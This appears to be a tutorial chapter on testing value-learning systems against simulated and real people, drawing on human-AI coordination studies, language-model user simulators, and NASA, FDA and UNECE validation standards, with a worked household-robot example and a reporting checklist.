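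The claim also holds only for the distribution of environments the tester sampled. A robot with a learned flowerbed penalty of 3.5 makes the wrong choice only when the detour takes 6 steps. If the map generator produces such a detour once in 1,000 maps, the robot has a 74% chance of passing all 299 tests. Its failure rate on maps from that generator is below 1%, but in a garden where the detour always takes 6 steps, it will trample the flowers on every walk.

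## Compare simulated people with real ones

A learner can pass 299 tests in a row without ever observing a real person. The tester programmed all the simulated walkers, and real people may plan, make mistakes and overlook paths in ways the tester didn't anticipate.

Simulated people resemble real ones closely enough if replacing them with real people would not change the test's result. Whether the walker notices the detour greatly affects the learned flowerbed penalty, so the simulation should get that right, but it can leave out whether they hum. Four methods provide evidence about whether the resemblance is close enough.

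| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pay people to pursue a set goal | Whether the learner recovers a known reward from human choices | What those people value themselves |
| Predict choices kept out of the fitting | Whether the model of behaviour is accurate in such situations | Which reward lies behind the behaviour |
| Compare patterns of error | Whether simulated people go wrong where real ones do | The same |
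| Ask people if they endorse the inferred values | Whether they accept the result on reflection | Whether they are right about themselves |

### Pay people to pursue a known reward

Experimental economists also need to know what their subjects want, so they use payments to set those preferences. Vernon Smith (1976) called this induced value theory in *Experimental economics*. Its first principle, given in Smith's (1980) *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, is that when two options differ only in how much they pay, and choosing costs nothing, people take the one that pays more. Suppose a buyer in a laboratory market can redeem a first token for $4 and a second for $3. The buyer, rich or poor, should want the second token at any price below $3, so the experimenter knows their demand without asking.

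To run the flowerbed test this way, the tester could pay people 10 cents a point to play it on a screen. With the usual rewards, the detour earns 60 cents and the short path earns 30. The planning and mistakes then come from real people, and the tester can still compare the learned penalty with the true penalty of 5.

Smith warned that pay is never a person's whole reward. People may find the task tiring, enjoy it as a game, or care what other participants earn. The experimenter knows the pay for each action but not how much the person minds the effort, so the action's net value is uncertain. Suppose each step takes a key press, which the person dislikes as much as losing a quarter of a point. The detour takes two more steps, so its advantage shrinks from 3 points to 2.5, and a learner that correctly assumes β = 1 infers a penalty of 4.5. That is still within the range of 4 to 6 that causes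 no regret on any flowerbed map. If each key press were as bad as losing more than half a point, the estimate would fall below 4.

Smith's remedies were to make the pay large compared with the effort, add a small commission for each trade (5 cents in two of the experiments) and keep each person's earnings private. Doubling the pay per point would bring the estimate to 4.75 if the learner accounts for players choosing more carefully when more is at stake. But the first principle covers only sure payments, so higher pay doesn't solve every problem. A cautious player may prefer a certain $4 to an even chance of $10, and where walkers can slip, the learner could mistake that caution for a stronger dislike of trampling.

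The bigger limitation is that the tester chooses the penalty. A player who avoids the bed to save 50 cents may not care about flowers, so a good result shows only that the learner can infer an assigned goal from human choices. People's own values can also interfere with the assigned goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cooking game in which making onion soup is the best strategy, but a player who dislikes onions might fetch only tomatoes. An agent trained with score-seeking partners did not adapt to this, and the pair produced worthless soups that mixed onions and tomatoes.

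Payment can still help measure what people care about. The tester could offer walkers increasing sums to cross a real flowerbed. If someone first accepts at about $3, sparing the flowers is worth roughly $3 to them, plus whatever they would pay to avoid the longer walk. The tester can compare that figure with what the learner inferred from the same person's unpaid walks. This method assumes the person weighs money sensibly, and it gives no figure for anyone who wouldn't cross at any price.

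Results from paid players also do not automatically apply elsewhere. Smith used the term "parallelism" for the hope that what holds in the laboratory should hold outside it when other conditions are similar. Further experiments can test this. If a critic suspects that people in their own gardens are more hurried than paid players, the tester can add time pressure to the paid task and see whether the learned penalty changes.

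### The same agents with simulated and human partners

Researchers have directly compared simulated and real people in games where a person and an AI agent work together. These studies mostly measure teamwork rather than learned rewards, but they show how well results with simulated people carry over to real ones.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soups. They recorded around 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, then trained two models to imitate the players, each on a separate half of the recordings. An AI agent trained with one model as its partner and was then tested with the other, the "proxy human", in place of a person.

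Agents trained only with other AI agents did far worse with the proxy human than with agents like themselves. The agent trained with a human model did much better. The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent for all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model beat the others in three kitchens and was about level with the best of them in two. The ranking was therefore the same as in simulation, but the advantage was smaller.

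Carroll and colleagues suspect this happened because people adapt and the proxy human could not. In one cramped kitchen, the AI-trained agents kept carrying soup along a fixed route even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to step aside. A simulated person who never learns can therefore make a poor agent look worse than it would be with real people.

The study also included what amounts to an inverse crime, because a planning program was tested with the proxy human while holding an exact copy of the proxy's policy. The program did well in that test. When it planned with the other imitation model, it got stuck in loops, even though both models came from the same set of recordings.

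Some of the real players didn't pursue the assigned goal. The researchers removed 41 games, some because they were broken or too short and others because the player was mainly getting in the agent's way, perhaps to see what would happen. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over one of the two AI-trained agents fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Testers should set their rules for excluding games in advance, because a player who ignores the assigned goal and enjoys blocking a robot is still showing a real preference.

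Later Overcooked research continued to test agents with people for the same reason. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a study that tested four agents with 25 people because people adapt to their partners in ways that are hard to predict. In a ring-shaped kitchen, only one agent beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner.

A more recent experiment comes closer to IRL because the agent has to infer what the person wants. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues trained an assistant to help a simulated person build a house in Minecraft without seeing the design, which was one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. They created the simulated builder by combining a planning program with data from 18 recorded sessions with five people. The builder needed 245 actions alone and 179 with the assistant, a 27% reduction. An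 assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only about four actions.

Sixteen real participants then built a house alone and with each assistant, in varying orders. They rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating one 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. The new assistant also significantly reduced the number of building actions participants needed. The two assistants therefore ranked in the same order with real people as with the simulated builder.

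The participants worked from a transparent blueprint on the screen, so the experimenters knew the goal, and a tester could score an assistant's guess at the design block by block. But each participant was paid a flat $20 however well they built, so the goal came from instructions, not pay. Smith thought such role-playing could be informative but more sensitive to who runs the experiment and who takes part. The participants also didn't choose the house themselves. With only 16 of them, the true failure rate could have been as high as 17% even if the assistant had helped every one.

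### Good prediction leaves the values open

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated builders with real ones by how well they predicted people's next actions and how fast they built. The table gives the log loss of the predictions for three of the simulated builders (lower is better).

| Builder | Log loss | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
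| Imitation only | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The roughly Boltzmann-rational builder, the closest to the usual demonstrator model in IRL, was by far the worst at predicting people and built much too fast. The builder that best predicted single actions built much too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. A tester who looked only at log loss would have chosen it over the builder that combined imitation with planning, which predicted slightly less well but finished houses at a human pace. Tests need to check whole episodes as well as single choices, and the held-out data should include new people and new maps. Otherwise the model may have learned only one group's habits on familiar maps.

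A model could predict everything a person does in a test and still be wrong about what they value. Suppose a neighbour always walks around the flowerbed. In one model the neighbour loves the flowers, and in another the neighbour fears the bees in them. Both models predict every summer walk on every map. But a robot running errands for the neighbour should go around the bed only if the first model is right, because bee stings don't harm robots. To tell which model is right, the tester needs to record walks in winter, when the bees are gone, or ask the neighbour.

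Checking a simulated person's predictions against real behaviour is more useful for ruling out a simulation than for confirming one. If the simulated person predicts people badly, recovering its values is weak evidence that the method would work on real people. Hong and colleagues' experiment with recorded Lunar Lander games supports treating prediction as a necessary check, because the reward error shrank as the learner's model moved towards human behaviour.

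### Language models as simulated people

Many developers now use language models to simulate users, which makes the ground truth less certain. In a gridworld, the tester writes both the reward and the planner, but a language model only receives its goal as an instruction. The tester cannot be sure that the model will pursue that goal, or pursue it as a person would.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 language models played customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, all served by the same AI agent. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, which is a fairer target than 100 because people differ too. The next table compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with the human customers.

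| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switching to a new approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks when serving people, but on up to 77.8% when serving simulated customers. These simulated customers were easier to work with than people, whereas the simulated partner in Overcooked was harder, so a tester can't assume that simulation will underestimate how well an agent does with people.

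In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on the hardest ones. These errors partly cancel in an average, which can hide them. Using a different model to play the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

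Each of these errors would distort a value-learning test in a different way. A real customer may reveal that they care more about price than speed only when they turn down an expensive flight. If a simulated customer lists every preference in the first message, the learner has little left to infer, so a high score is weak evidence that it can infer preferences.

If simulated people are too polite, a learner can also read too much into their complaints. Suppose simulated customers complain about a delay 20% of the time if they mind it a lot and 1% of the time if they don't. If both kinds of customer are equally common, a learner trained on them will assign a 95% probability that a customer who complains minds a lot. If the true rates for people are 60% and 30%, that probability should be only 67%. If simulated people also vary less than real ones, the learner's posterior will be too narrow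 for real users. The inferred values may be wrong for the groups that the simulation represents worst, even when the average looks accurate.

The model may also behave in ways that its instructions don't describe. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) examined 24 simulated users in coding and writing tasks and found that they showed patterns real users don't and missed some that real users do. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, one model playing the customer sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A learner could accurately infer the values of such a simulated person and still arrive at a reward that differs from the one in the instructions.

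In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether better simulated users lead to better results with people. They trained copies of one assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person, and another was the same model after further training on real users' messages. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants at a time and chose the better reply at each turn.

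When paired with the role-playing user it had practised with, the first assistant improved its score from AI judges from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant that had practised with the fitted user to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time, and to the first assistant 57.3% of the time.

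Suh and colleagues had already seen the problem in a simpler check, where the role-play assistant scored 72.9 with the fitted user, against 82.5 for the assistant trained with that user. Researchers testing value learning can likewise train or tune a learner with one kind of simulated person and test it with another. A larger model for the role-playing user brought no significant improvement, but a larger one for the fitted user did help.

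Fitting a model to human data doesn't guarantee that it will behave like people, however. In Zhou and colleagues' customer service tasks, four models specialised for simulating users or sounding human did worse than many general ones, apparently because they followed complicated instructions poorly. The data and the model both have to suit the task. Describing the known differences between simulated and real people in the prompt may not be enough either. In a small trial on 50 tasks, doing so made some habits more human but lowered the overall resemblance score from 70.9 to 64.6.

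### Ask people whether they endorse the result

The remaining method is to show people what the learner inferred and ask whether it is right. Few people can judge a list of weights, so the tester should show them what the robot would do: "On this map, the robot would cross your flowerbed to save six steps. Is that what you would want?" People also need time to reflect, so they should see where the inferred values lead to surprising choices, hear the argument for another answer, and answer again some days later.

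People's judgements can expose a mistake in the tester's reward. In Zhou and colleagues' study, an automatic check scored each task by whether the company's database ended in the expected state. The human customers judged 70.6% of the tasks that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of the tasks that passed it to be failed or only partly successful. The check has known faults, and a satisfied customer may not notice a wrong entry, so either can be wrong. But even a learner that matched the automatic reward perfectly would often have scored tasks differently from the customers.

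People may endorse an account of themselves because it is flattering or sounds confident. To measure this bias, the tester can mix in decoys, which are deliberately wrong rewards presented in the same style. The paid task is a good place to start because the correct reward is known. Suppose a reward has an even chance of being correct before players see it. If players accept the correct reward 80% of the time and decoys 60% of the time, a reward they accept has only a 57% chance of being correct. If they accept decoys 10% of the time, that chance is 89%. The tester can't tell these cases apart by asking whether a single result looks reasonable, as Brown and colleagues did in the pilot that reached 72% accuracy.

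### Move to real users in stages

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. For a value learner, the sequence could have four stages. The tester should set each stage's limits before it starts, and formal validation standards can help.

1. **Simulated people.** Include planners fitted to human recordings and at least one that the learner's designers haven't seen. Stop if regret exceeds the limit with any planner that the human data don't rule out, or if the learner is confident in a wrong reward.
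2. **Paid tasks.** Give real people the same maps and a known reward, and raise the pay for some of them to check for effort costs. Stop if regret under the paid reward exceeds the limit, or if the learner does worse than one that ignores the behaviour. Also stop if the best learner in simulation is no longer the best with people. The simulated people then need refitting, and the next comparison needs new participants.
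3. **People's own goals, with the learner only making suggestions.** Compare its inferences with later choices and with what people endorse. Stop if they accept its account of their values about as often as they accept decoys, or if the errors fall mainly on one group.
4. **Ordinary use, limited to actions that people can undo.** Stop after any serious harm, or if people correct the system more often than the third stage predicted.

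A trial should include more people when the stakes are higher, because a small trial without a serious failure rules out only high failure rates. The result also applies only to people like the participants, so a trial with students provides little evidence about older people.

The fourth stage has no fixed end, because people change their behaviour once a system responds to it. A walker might start taking very long detours to teach the robot about flowers, and a learner that still assumes ordinary walking would infer far too large a penalty. Carroll and colleagues suggest regularly recording people with the current version of an agent and retraining the human model on the new data. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulated user has to stay realistic as the assistant changes. If the demonstrator model no longer predicts what users do, the system should stop acting on new inferences until it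 has passed the paid tasks again.

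## Apply validation standards to the simulation

Engineers who build spacecraft, implants and driverless cars also have to decide how far to trust a simulation. Their standards give testers precise terms and a way to match the amount of evidence to the stakes. In a value-learning test, these standards would apply to the simulated person and environment, while the learner is the product under test, like a new implant.

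### What the terms mean

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) uses the same definitions for every kind of model. Verification means determining how far a model complies with its requirements and specifications, and validation means determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended uses. A tester verifies the flowerbed simulation by checking, for example, that each crossing lowers the walker's reward by 5. To validate it, the tester has to compare it with people walking past real flowerbeds.

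In the handbook that accompanies the standard, NASA (2026) defines uncertainty quantification as identifying all relevant sources of uncertainty and putting numbers on them, in the inputs and the outputs. Some uncertainty is inherent variation, like the flowerbed walker's random mistakes. The rest comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the walker's β. Assuming a β of 0.5 instead of 1 raised the learned penalty from 4.9 to nearly 8, so an interval that covered only sampling error would be much too narrow.

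"Context of use" is a term from medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the guidance *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023) because manufacturers often gave no clear reason to trust a model in the context where they used it. In a webinar with the same title, FDA (2024) defined context of use as the model's role and scope in answering a question of interest. The question must be specific and about the real world. For a metal implant, "Is it safe?" is too broad, but a manufacturer could ask whether the implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load. The manufacturer then describes the model, its main inputs and outputs, and any other evidence that will help answer the question.

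### What the rules require and whom they bind

NASA wrote the first version of its standard partly in response to findings by the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current version, 7009B, dates from March 2024 and has 43 requirements. Most require a record of something, such as a model's intended use, assumptions, limits or known defects. Anyone who uses a model outside the range where NASA has verified and validated it must attach a warning to the results. The standard is binding only where a contract or a programme's directives cite it, though NASA highly recommends it for decisions that could significantly affect human safety or a mission's success.

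The FDA's guidance builds on a voluntary standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), usually called V&V 40. The 2018 edition is still the latest, and the current overview, ASME (2026), also lists a worked example about part of a knee implant. The FDA describes nine steps, from stating the question to reporting the evidence. It asks manufacturers to justify their plan before collecting the evidence, then judge whether the results are good enough. Manufacturers have no legal duty to follow these recommendations.

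The rules for driverless vehicles are newer and stricter. A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global regulation for these vehicles in June 2026, and it was due to enter into force in late July, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). A parallel proposal for countries to adopt worldwide, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), requires tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, then monitoring of vehicles in use. These rules bind manufacturers through the countries that apply them. The EU, which supports the UN rules, adopted its own for fully automated vehicles in 2022. Its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 includes a credibility assessment for virtual test tools.

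### More evidence when more is at stake

NASA suggests rating a decision by how much harm it could cause if it is wrong and by how much the simulation influences it. The influence is highest when there is no other evidence and lowest when there are ample observations of the real system. The table shows when a project should apply the whole standard ("full"), when managers can decide whether to ("discretion"), and when there is no strong reason to ("optional").

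| Influence of the simulation | Negligible harm | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Optional | Discretion | Full | Full | Full |
| Significant | Optional | Discretion | Discretion | Full | Full |
| Moderate | Optional | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Full |
| Minor | Optional | Optional | Optional | Discretion | Discretion |
| Negligible | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Discretion |

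NASA then grades the evidence from 0 to 4 on eleven factors, including verification, validation and how well the team knows which inputs affect the result. It advises against combining the grades, so flawless code can't make up for a poor comparison with reality. The standard leaves each project to set its own minimum grades in advance and requires it to report where it fell short.

The FDA combines the same two scales into "model risk" and recommends considering how likely a harm is as well as how severe. The manufacturer uses the model risk to choose how rigorous each part of the evidence needs to be. A laboratory test of an implant, for example, might use one sample, several samples or a statistically meaningful number. Similarly, a tester validating a simulated walker could record one person, a few people or a large sample.

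According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the UN rules rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The rules have no single pass mark. More serious hazards should need stronger evidence, because a reviewer has to find the argument convincing for each hazard.

### Standards for simulated values

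None of these documents contains requirements for simulating what people value. The UN and EU rules cover road vehicles. NASA's standard is general enough to apply to a simulated person, but it binds only work done by or for NASA. The FDA's guidance covers models built from physics or other first principles and excludes machine learning, so it would not cover a learned reward even inside a medical device.

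Guidance written for AI uses some of the same ideas. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* applies context of use to AI models that support decisions about drugs. It is not binding and was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Draft Guidance on AI in Drug Development Explained* (2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published guidance on the statistics of AI benchmarks that could help a tester report scores (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*).

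All of these standards therefore apply to a household robot only by analogy. AI and product-safety laws may still apply to the robot itself, so its manufacturer needs to check the laws wherever it plans to sell the robot.

### A household robot tested only in simulation

Suppose a company has built a robot that clears old post and packaging from kitchen tables. The robot watches a resident sort 100 items and infers how much they mind losing something they wanted. It then clears the table and can ask the resident about any item. The company has tested it only on simulated residents and has to decide whether to let it throw things away in real homes without asking.

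The ground-truth reward is measured in minutes of the resident's time. It subtracts 50 minutes for losing a wanted item, and half a minute each for looking at an item properly and for answering a question about it. Each item the resident sorts has a 4% chance of being wanted, so looking saves 2 minutes on average, or 1.5 after subtracting the time spent looking. A Boltzmann-rational resident with β = 1 therefore looks at 82% of items before discarding them. The learner correctly infers the 50-minute figure when given everything else. The robot therefore asks about any item with more than a 1% chance of being wanted.

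This result comes from an inverse crime, because the simulated residents choose exactly as the learner assumes. Real residents may sometimes sweep things into the bin absent-mindedly. The next table shows what the learner would infer from unlimited data if residents did this with some items and chose normally for the rest.

| Items discarded without thinking | Learned cost of losing a wanted item | Robot asks if the chance of it being wanted is above |
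|---|---|---|
| None | 50 minutes | 1% |
| 10% | 38 minutes | 1.3% |
| 25% | 24 minutes | 2.1% |
| 50% | 3.3 minutes | 15% |

With the most absent-minded residents, the robot stops asking about items that have a 4% chance of being wanted. If ten of these appear each week, it throws away about 21 wanted things a year. Replacing them takes the resident 17 hours, while answering the robot's questions would have taken just over four. Some losses are worse, since a lost prescription could lead to a severe injury, which NASA classes as significant harm.

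The simulation's influence on the decision is controlling because the company has no evidence from homes, similar robots or any other credible model. NASA would apply its whole standard to this decision because it combines controlling influence with significant harm.

The company could also have the robot keep items in a box for a month before throwing them away. Most mistakes would then cause only minor harm, as long as residents knew to look there. A trial in real homes could reduce the simulation's influence on the decision to moderate. Either change would move the decision into the "discretion" part of NASA's table, and the box might cost less than a better simulation.

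If the company keeps the original plan, its context of use might read: "Simulated residents will provide the only evidence for deciding whether the robot may discard post and packaging without asking in one-adult homes." The question of interest could be whether the robot will throw away fewer than one wanted item per home per year.

### The evidence the company needs

The company needs evidence about each of the four parts of its test.

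| Part | Evidence that it works as designed | Evidence that it represents real homes | Uncertainty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Items in the bin are gone for good, and the robot can see what the resident sees | The mix of items, and the share that people later want, match counts from real homes | How much that share varies between homes |
| Simulated resident | A resident with no lapses looks at 82% of the items | Recorded residents look, skip items and change their minds about as often | The range of lapse rates that the recordings allow |
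| Ground-truth reward | The program charges 50 minutes for each loss and half a minute for each question | Replacement times, paid choices and residents' own judgements point to similar costs | The spread between people and between methods |
| Score | The program's regret matches calculations by hand | Robots with better scores lose fewer wanted things in supervised trials | An interval across independent residents, and the result for the worst-served group |

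The company can already decide which of these to improve first by changing the inputs and seeing how much the results change, which NASA calls sensitivity analysis. Here, the robot stops asking about items with a 4% chance of being wanted once residents discard more than about 39% of items without thinking. The company therefore needs to find out whether real residents are above or below that threshold. Sampling error from 100 items matters less, because the learned cost has a standard error of only about 6 minutes when the resident has no lapses.

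The FDA accepts what it calls population-based validation, in which a manufacturer compares a range of simulated patients with data from a real population instead of checking each patient separately. For the robot, that comparison has to include how much residents differ from each other, because a simulation can match the average resident and still mispredict the robot's behavior. Suppose half of real residents never lapse and the other half lapse on 50% of items. Together they look at 61% of items, as would a simulated population in which everyone lapses on 25%. In the simulation, the robot asks every resident about items with a 4% chance of being wanted. In real homes, it would stop asking half of the residents about those items.

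NASA's validation grades show how much validation the company still has to do. A model with a sound and well-explained design but no comparison with measurements gets a 1. Grade 2 requires agreement with measurements from a similar system, and grade 3 with measurements from the real system in a representative environment. Grade 4 requires agreement with measurements from the real system in its operating environment, across its full range of operation.

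The company's simulated resident can score at most 1. Recording volunteers as they sort prepared piles of post in a laboratory could raise the score to 2, and recording residents as they sort their own post in a furnished test flat could raise it to 3. To score 4, the company would need recordings from the full range of homes where the robot will work, but it could make all of these recordings without having the robot throw anything away.

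A more detailed simulation can replace measurements only if it already meets the conditions for the relevant grade. Agreement between two simulated residents therefore doesn't validate either one if nobody has compared them with people.

If the company uses AI to simulate residents, NASA's handbook also recommends that the training data include unusual situations as well as normal ones. NASA warns that a model trained on data that is "too clean" may be unable to handle noisy real-world inputs. Recordings of volunteers could be too clean, because people who know they are being watched may be less likely to discard things without thinking.

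### Nobody can crash-test a value

An engineer who doubts a simulated car crash can crash a real car and compare the two. The company can similarly compare its simulated resident's behaviour with recordings. But it has no instrument for measuring how much a resident minds losing a letter, so it can't directly check the ground-truth reward of 50 minutes. This is the most serious weakness in the analogy, because every score in the test depends on that reward.

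One reply is that other fields also validate models of things they can't observe directly. A metal implant can heat up during an MRI scan, and manufacturers use models to predict the energy it absorbs and the damage to surrounding tissue. The FDA acknowledges that such models are very difficult to check with clinical data, so manufacturers compare them with laboratory tests. NASA often builds one-of-a-kind systems that it can rarely test in flight, and it accepts comparisons with similar systems as long as the report states how similar they are.

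The closest equivalent for values is a paid task with a known reward. A laboratory test of an implant is informative because the same physics applies in the laboratory and in the patient, but no equally well-tested theory connects how people sort letters for pay with how they sort their own. The company therefore still needs other evidence about the reward.

That evidence can come from several sources with different weaknesses. The company could record how long residents take to replace lost items, ask what they would pay to get an item back, and check whether they approve of what the robot would do with their post. If residents spend about 50 minutes replacing a lost item, but the learner infers from their behaviour that losing it is as bad as losing 3.3 minutes, the company has good reason to suspect that the learner's demonstrator model is wrong. This check works poorly for a photograph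 that can't be replaced. The sources could also share a bias. Someone who underestimates how much they will miss a photograph may discard it carelessly, offer little to get it back and approve of a robot that throws it away.

The robot's mistakes can also be harder to notice than an implant's. A patient will probably notice a burn from an overheated implant, but a resident may never learn that an invitation arrived and the robot threw it away. Relying on complaints would miss such losses, so the robot should photograph everything it discards and regularly ask the resident to review a random sample.

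The reply is therefore partly right. Indirect evidence can show that a ground-truth reward is a reasonable stand-in for what residents care about, and can identify some clearly wrong rewards. But it is hard to justify grading the reward above 2 on NASA's scale, because a 3 requires measurements of the real thing being modeled. The company should report this grade separately from the simulated resident's, since a resident who behaves realistically could still have the wrong values.

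### Reporting checklist

NASA requires that reports to decision-makers state the uncertainty in the results, any criteria the model failed to meet, and the qualifications of the people who built and used it. It also recommends including dissenting technical opinions. The checklist below adapts these rules to tests of value learning.

1. **Decision.** State the question about the real world, who will decide it, and the context of use.
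2. **Stakes.** Describe the worst plausible harm, how likely it is and who would suffer it. List any evidence besides the simulation.
3. **Pass criteria.** Give the acceptable regret, the serious errors to count separately and the minimum grades for evidence, with the date when the tester fixed them.
4. **Information given to the learner.** List the planner, transition probabilities, discount factor, known rewards and any preference for certain kinds of reward.
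5. **Environments.** Define the whole family, explain how the tester chose the held-out environments, and confirm that plausible errors in the reward would cause regret there.
6. **Simulated people.** Describe every planner and its settings. Say which ones the learner's designers had seen, and which share the learner's assumptions.
7. **Ground-truth rewards.** Explain where the numbers came from, whose values they represent and what they leave out.
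8. **Verification.** Report the results of the code checks, including recovery of known rewards, along with any unresolved warnings or defects.
9. **Validation.** For each part of the simulation, name the real data used for comparison, say how closely the data resemble the intended use, and report the disagreements. If there were no real data, say so.
10. **Scores.** Give the average, the worst case and the result for each group, alongside results for a learner that ignored the behaviour and for agents trained on the true reward. Include every run, and explain any exclusions.
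11. **Uncertainty.** Report the number of independent tests and the intervals. Separate chance variation from lack of knowledge, and show which assumptions would reverse the decision if they were wrong.
12. **Limits of use.** List the people, homes and tasks that the evidence covers. Attach a warning to any result from outside that range.
13. **Review.** Name the people who built, ran and reviewed the test, with their qualifications and any ties to the company. Include dissenting opinions.
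14. **Acceptance and expiry.** Name the person who accepts the remaining risk. List the changes that would make the result out of date, such as a new version of the learner or residents who have begun to act differently around the robot.
15. **Records.** Keep the code, random seeds, learned rewards and raw results so that someone else can repeat the test.
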